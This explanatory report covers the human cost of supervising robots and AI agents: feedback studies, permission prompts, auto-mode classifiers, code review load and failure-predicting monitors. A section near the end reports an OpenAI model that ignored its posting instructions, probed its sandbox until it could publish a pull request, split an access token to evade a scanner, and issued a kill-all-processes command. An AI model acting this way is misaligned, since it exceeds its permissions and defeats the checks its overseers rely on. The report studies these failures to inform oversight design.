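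Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, recorded how much human time this kind of feedback takes. They wanted a learning agent to complete its training without a single catastrophic mistake, so a person checked every action before it took effect. If an action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the Blocker, was trained to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the checking.

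Two of the researchers oversaw agents playing three Atari games, which they slowed down to a pace they could follow. A catastrophe in Pong meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it meant shooting the player's own barriers, and in Road Runner it meant losing a life on the first level. A person can prevent each of these mistakes at the last moment, so the overseers didn't need to be good at the games.

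After 4 to 4.5 hours of oversight per game, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. When the agent received large penalties but its actions weren't blocked, it kept causing catastrophes in all three games.

Saunders and colleagues break down the human time C as

C = t × ρ × N,

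where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. More than 99% of the observations were harmless.

The ratio ρ was as low as 166 only because the agent was new and kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting 120 examples to teach the Blocker to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. Teaching a well-behaved robot this way takes a lot of human time because the supervisor so rarely sees what it would do wrong.

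Their other estimate is for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms in which the player can walk off a ledge and die. They reckon that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. At the 0.8 seconds per observation they recorded for Pong, watching them all would take about two and a half years without a break.

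Both estimates extrapolate from the learning algorithms of 2017, and Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the human labor. An agent could seek out catastrophes early in its training, perhaps in a simulator, or call the person only when it approaches danger or something unfamiliar. But to prevent every catastrophe, the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of danger. The owner of a box robot can tolerate an occasional dirty rug, so the robot can manage with far fewer examples than these estimates assume.

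A few wrong labels can matter a lot, as the researchers also found with Road Runner. Agents in this game can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented this until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then found that it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, a position that the Blocker didn't classify as dangerous. The researchers looked through the 20,000 frames they had labelled, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This is a single case, but it suggests that checking old labels can be a better use of time than adding new ones.

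### How hard people find it

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, timed 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis who watched videos of a kitchen robot and explained how they wanted it to behave. A questionnaire took them an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds, and comments in their own words, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes 16 seconds. They also compared pairs of robot settings. A full set required 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, when they had completed about 41.

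That is about 44 seconds per comparison. At this pace, the 500 queries with which several formats did well in the 2022 simulations would take about six hours. Most households would probably need less time, because the participants had severe impairments and a video takes longer to judge than a single move. A robot that chose its comparisons well would also need far fewer than a full set. Still, the estimate shows how much the time per query can vary.

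How long an answer took was also a poor guide to how demanding people found it. Participants rated open comments as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although the comments took two minutes longer. One participant was so tired from the comparisons they had just finished that the open comments seemed hard work too. Shankar and colleagues used a language model to turn the comments into rules for the robot. This saves the user effort, but somebody has to check the rules, as occupational therapists did in their study.

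Merker and colleagues compared preference questions, in which people choose between two movements, with physical demonstrations, in which they move the robot's arm by hand. Two separate groups of 12 people completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The group that answered questions reported much lower physical demand (3.8, compared with 31.7). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4, compared with 24.2), but this difference could easily be due to chance. With physical demand excluded, the two groups' workload scores were nearly equal (20.1 and 22.7). Answering preference questions is clearly less physical work, but there is no evidence that it requires less thinking.

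Telling people which feature the robot was unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop, did reduce their workload, and it improved the reward that the robot learned. This fits the argument in Merker and colleagues' earlier paper that asking about many features when only a few matter wastes people's limited attention and makes their answers worse. However, one participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features without guidance. As in the earlier study, the explanations always named the right feature.

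The effort of giving a demonstration also depends on the equipment. *DexDirect* (2026) compared the workload of guiding a robot arm directly by hand with that of using two remote-control systems. On a scale where lower is better, direct guidance scored 2.01 and the remote systems 3.08 and 3.81. Most of the difference was in mental effort. People who moved the arm themselves did more physical work, but they didn't have to translate their own movements into the robot's.

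Waiting can cancel out the benefit of an easy question. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), people demonstrated a task by remote control and then answered preference questions. They rated the resulting robot as better at the task than one that had learned from demonstrations alone, but they didn't find the method significantly easier. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several people complained about the wait.

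None of these studies tested corrections, demonstrations, rankings and approvals with the same people on the same task, so their measurements can't replace the costs that Anand and Saisubramanian assumed in their experiments.

### Missed and needless corrections

The rule that silence means approval relies on the person noticing every mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each of 60 people supervised a real robot arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm towards a different hole at any time. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often, but the robot followed a fixed plan. Without help, a weak robot would have failed in 75% of its attempts and a competent one in 25%.

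| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that would have failed | 48 of 64 | 16 of 64 |
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Wrong decisions per person (calculated) | 5.7 | 5.2 |

People made about the same number of mistakes with both robots. They let too many of the weak robot's failures pass and interfered too often when the competent robot was doing well. Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse because they thought people would trust a competent robot more. They now suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

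The timing of the corrections followed the same pattern. On efficient paths, people corrected the competent robot with an average of 14% of its route left, and the weak one with less than 5% left. Corrections at that point can still stop a shape from going into the wrong hole, but they would be too late for the box robot, which does its damage on the way.

People missed fewer failures in the second half of the session, so practice helps. Corrections that took more physical effort tended to be more precise, although the link was weak. This suggests that people who are tired or in a hurry will give worse corrections.

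A simulated person always picks the behaviour with the higher score, but real people can have good reason to choose differently. In the user study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips of a robot's behaviour, with each clip's score displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower score, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy. A simulated person would never give such an answer, even though it may be exactly the information needed to correct the robot.

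### Effects on the learned penalties

Random mistakes at the rates Wang and colleagues found would do little harm in the box problem, as long as the forest averages many answers about each kind of push. It would predict a penalty of 8.9 to 9.7, instead of 10, for pushing the box over the rug, and 0.2 to 1, instead of 0, for pushing it over bare floor.

The same mistakes matter much more if harm is rare and the robot has only a few answers about each situation. Suppose an owner answers 300 random questions, of which three concern something harmful, and objects to 9.8% of the harmless moves. The robot then receives about 29 false objections and three real ones. If each objection concerns a different situation, the robot cannot tell the false ones from the real ones, and it will avoid many harmless moves. A missed objection is worse, because if the robot has only one example of a particular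 kind of harm and the owner misses it, the robot learns that the action is safe.

Asking again is a cheap remedy. At 5 seconds per answer, repeating the 32 questions that drew an objection takes less than three minutes, and it would leave about three false objections if the owner's mistakes were independent. (The error rates come from people correcting a moving robot, so they are only a rough guide to how people would answer questions.)

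Asking again doesn't correct bias, because a biased person gives the same wrong answer every time, and each answer makes the robot more certain of the wrong penalty. If an owner never objects to dirt near the front door, for instance, the robot will learn that the rug there is safe to cross. It can't tell whether the owner doesn't mind the dirt or can't see the door from the sofa.

Inconsistent answers may come from two people who disagree. If one resident objects to every push over the rug, the other objects to none and each answers half the questions, a forest that averages their answers predicts a penalty of 5. This matches neither resident's view, but in practice the stricter one gets their way, because a robot with enough slack avoids any positive penalty. A forest that picks the most common label reproduces the view of whoever answers more often.

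People can also seem inconsistent because the robot's model of their preferences is too simple. Shankar and colleagues describe a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it startles them. A robot that learned separate scores for speed and noise and added them would rate fast and silent as the best combination.

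A late interruption labels the wrong moves, and a delay of one more move can reverse what the robot learns. Suppose three of the ten moves on the direct route push the box over the rug, and the owner interrupts once. The table shows what the forest would predict, assuming it averages the labels of the moves the robot made.

| Delay | Penalty for pushing over the rug | Penalty for pushing over bare floor | Total for the direct route | Total for the 14-move detour |
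|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves | 3.3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Three moves | 0 | 1.4 | 10 | 20 |

When the owner objects two moves late, the robot still links the objection to its last push over the rug, so it learns to take the detour. With a delay of three moves, it links the objection to the bare floor beyond the rug and wrongly learns that the rug is the safest surface in the room. If the owner is always three moves late, every run reinforces this error.

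Saisubramanian and colleagues list biased and delayed feedback among the main obstacles to using these methods in the real world. If an agent makes a move every 2 seconds, a three-move delay is only 6 seconds, and someone giving feedback while cooking could easily take that long to respond.

### Willingness to help

*Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reports a survey that asked people whether they would tolerate side effects and help to reduce them. The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for a preliminary questionnaire. They then invited 300 people to two further surveys and received 183 valid responses to each. One was about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The other was about an autonomous vehicle that drives fast through potholes or brakes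 hard at stop signs.

People were willing to tolerate mild to moderate side effects that were not safety-critical, but wanted as few of them as possible. Tolerance varied between people and fell as the effects became more severe. Respondents also said they would help by giving feedback, marking areas where the system could operate safely or changing the surroundings. Most would accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, in return for fewer side effects. They were more positive about this trade-off for the vehicle, which Saisubramanian attributes to human drivers also taking detours to avoid bumpy roads.

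The survey is reasonable evidence that people don't reject the idea of teaching a machine they have bought. It is much weaker evidence of how long they would keep teaching it, because the situations were hypothetical and nobody had to give any feedback. Someone who agrees to help a vacuum cleaner may be imagining a few taps on a phone rather than 25 minutes of questions to find three examples of harm. Even in the survey, 117 of the 300 people invited did not provide a valid response, though effort may not have been the reason.

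Examples of people sustaining the effort are harder to find in the research. Saunders and colleagues watched for more than four hours per game, but they were researchers with a stake in the result. The participants in Shankar and colleagues' study had a strong reason to want a well-adjusted robot, but the comparisons still exhausted them within half an hour.

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the probability of getting an answer stays the same over time. If an owner instead answers 60% of the robot's questions in the first week, and that share falls by a tenth every week, the owner will answer only 23% by the tenth week. A robot that still expects 60% will plan on feedback it won't receive, and if it takes silence for approval, it will treat the owner's loss of interest as a sign that its behaviour has improved.

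## What the cost implies for overseeing deployed agents

Agents built on language models now edit files, send messages and run programs on people's computers. Like the owner of the box robot, the people supervising them can't check everything. Most of the evidence on how people cope with this comes from programming, where developers already use these agents heavily and the software records what users approve and reject.

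### Four controls and the feedback they resemble

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it originally asked for approval before writing any file or running any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users can also interrupt the agent, list commands that it may run without asking, or review the finished work. Each of these controls is similar but not identical to a kind of feedback from the side-effect experiments.

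| Control | Closest form of feedback | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Approval of a single action | A refusal stops the action but may teach the agent nothing lasting |
| Interruption | Correction | Many interruptions have nothing to do with harm |
| List of allowed actions | Permission to change a feature | One entry can permit almost anything |
| Later review | Delayed feedback | The reviewer can reject the result but can't undo what the agent did on the way |

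When an owner rejected one of the box robot's moves, the robot learned a penalty and applied it to similar moves later. When a user rejects a deployed agent's command, the command doesn't run, and the refusal stays in the conversation, where it may influence the rest of the session. The next session normally starts without it unless somebody saves a rule, so a user could end up refusing the same kind of command in every session. But a prompt lets the user prevent harm instead of only recording it, and it concerns an action the agent is about to take, whereas the simulated robots asked about random moves.

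Users interrupt agents for many reasons, so an agent that labelled its last action as harmful after every interruption would often be wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a language model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

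A rule on an agent's list of allowed actions can be much broader than the permissions that Zhang and colleagues' office robot asked for, such as permission to open door 2. A rule that allows any Python command covers whatever a Python program can do, including deleting files and sending data elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% had rules for Python and similar tools that allowed nearly as much.

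Later reviewers usually look at a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase. They attach their comments to particular lines, so late feedback is less likely to be applied to the wrong action. But they don't see everything the agent did to produce the code, and rejecting the code won't restore a database the agent deleted along the way.

### What carries over from the experiments

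Some findings from the simulated rooms and roads should hold for any agent, because they follow from arithmetic or from how answers become labels. For instance, collecting examples of rare harm will still take a lot of human time, and silence will still be an unreliable sign of consent.

The ranking of the formats is much less likely to carry over. Corrections did best when a program interrupted exactly at the harmful move and the agent then retrained its model of penalties. A language-model agent doesn't normally retrain after an interruption, and none of the side-effect studies tested whether it would learn more from interruptions than from refused prompts. Figures such as 500 queries don't transfer either, because a language model has already learned many common preferences but must handle far more kinds of situations than the box robot.

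The experiments therefore give no reason to replace permission prompts with interruptions, but they do suggest comparing how much harm each control prevents for the attention it takes. There is direct evidence on this from 2026.

### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99% of prompts if one in 100 were dangerous.

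A controlled experiment is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

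The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer protecting a real database would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts with its own software. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout. (It could still be misleading if the testers who reached 50 prompts were mainly the ones who clicked fastest.)

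People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of these rejections may be because users prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, but they show that people read the plans.

Users also change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist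 anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The data can't settle this because they don't show how closely users were watching during uninterrupted turns.

Strict permission prompts can also lead people to turn the checks off. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. A product that prompts users about everything may therefore end up with less oversight than one that prompts them less often.

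### The load on reviewers

If people stop checking individual actions, they might check the finished work instead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

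Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
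| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave about twice as many approvals without comments as before. If the shares and the total volume start from comparable periods, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Quality did not visibly fall. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The missing human reviews may have been catching little that mattered, or the damage may take longer to appear. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and encouraged their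 use, so other companies may see a smaller surge.

Other studies suggest that the pressure on reviewers isn't limited to one firm. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 surveyed reviewers said that more pull requests have needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and finds that human comments per thousand changed lines have fallen by about half since early 2024. Part of that fall could be due to AI-written changes being longer.

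Automated review doesn't clearly solve the problem of volume for human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether developers who used AI for review had less difficulty with the volume, and its results did not support the idea that such tools remove the difficulty. Interviews suggested that people may adopt the tools because of the extra volume.

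### A program that approves actions

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In August 2026, the company made it the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic describes three levels of checking:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check, as do actions covered by narrow rules the user has written. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows all Python commands.
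2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, the model that does the approving. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

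In the experiment with paid testers, people rejected dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode did less well on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, missing 17% of 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000.

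Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Approval of one action also doesn't settle whether a similar one is acceptable. The box robot's forest had to generalize from single answers in the same way, but a wrong guess about consent can do far more harm than dirtying a rug.

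### When each step looks acceptable

A person or program that checks actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from a sequence of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During a test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

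The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened the pull request. OpenAI soon closed the request, but that couldn't undo what other participants had already learned from reading it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces when the program ran. A supervisor who saw only the separate steps might well have approved each one.

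OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long runs and gave users a better view of what it was doing. It also added a monitor that, like the controllers Srivastava and colleagues trained to judge a complete trip, takes the whole run into account. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. With this monitor, the supervisor gets fewer questions, but each takes longer to answer because it concerns hours of work.

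When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no rates. It judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process on the machine that the model had permission to kill. The low rating makes sense for the outcome but less so for the risk, since the command failed only because it timed out.

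OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt people less often.

### Accurate warnings that make things worse

A monitor can predict failures accurately and still do harm by intervening. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether an agent would fail at its current task. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a failing case a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time. If the critic's predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

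The table shows success rates for three agents on questions that require several facts and on simulated household tasks. It also gives the range across four versions, since each of the two kinds of intervention was tested with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence.

| Agent | Questions, agent alone | Questions, with critic | Household tasks, agent alone | Household tasks, with critic |
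|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version improved any agent's answers, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 percentage points. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would have succeeded straight away without them. After an intervention took away a correct action, the agent often abandoned the right answer and started an unnecessary search.

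Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is then

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks, and the critic rescues half of those but ruins 10% of the rest. The agent gains 5 points and loses 9. The intervention would pay off only if the agent failed more than about 17% of the time.

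Better predictions would bring only limited gains. In one comparison with Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 51% with the critic and 49% with equally frequent random interventions. Even if the system had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, the three agents would have gained only 4 to 8 points on the questions. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend estimating p, r and d in a trial on about 50 tasks before turning on such a monitor. In their trial with household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which put the threshold at 82%. The value of p was about 89%, above that threshold, and the intervention helped.

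The study measured failed tasks rather than harm. If p is instead the share of runs that would do harm, and preventing one such run is worth ruining w tasks, the threshold for p becomes d/(wr + d). With w = 10 and the same rates of rescue and disruption as in the first example, intervening is worthwhile if more than 2% of runs would do harm. A monitor that is too disruptive for catching ordinary mistakes could therefore still be worth using to prevent deleted databases. The agents in the study were fairly small or are no longer current, so the formula is more likely than the percentages to apply to other agents.

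### Who should decide

The case for having a person approve every consequential action is that only the people concerned know what they will tolerate, and that approval in advance can prevent irreversible harm. Even Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But this case depends on the person really considering each request. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests can burden users, and that handing over a decision is ineffective if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from looser rules, but the experiment with the testers supports this claim.

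A second position is that an agent should ask only about actions that are irreversible or that it is unsure about. This would save overseers a great deal of attention. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes agents that request confirmation when their confidence drops. Claude Code already stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

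This approach fails when the agent is confident and wrong. The small models that Kovalenko and Redchych tested didn't ask which of two contacts the user meant, and OpenAI's model didn't ask before publishing its results. Someone other than the agent should therefore list which actions count as irreversible, and a program should enforce the list.

The third position is that automated monitors should decide and refer hard cases to people. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor has the error rates that Anthropic measured on real cases and ordinary traffic. In 1,000 actions, it would block an average of about four harmless ones and 0.83 dangerous ones. If a person then checked everything it blocked, they would review about five actions instead of 1,000, and about one in six of those would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 overall.

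The current evidence supports this arrangement for routine work, as long as people still approve plans and irreversible actions, where their attention is most useful. The weakness is that nobody reviews the actions the monitor approves. In the same example, about one approved action in 6,000 would be dangerous, so a person spot-checking approvals at 5 seconds each would need about eight hours to find one. Even Anthropic, which could draw on its own employees' sessions, had only 52 real examples of overstepping to test its classifier on.
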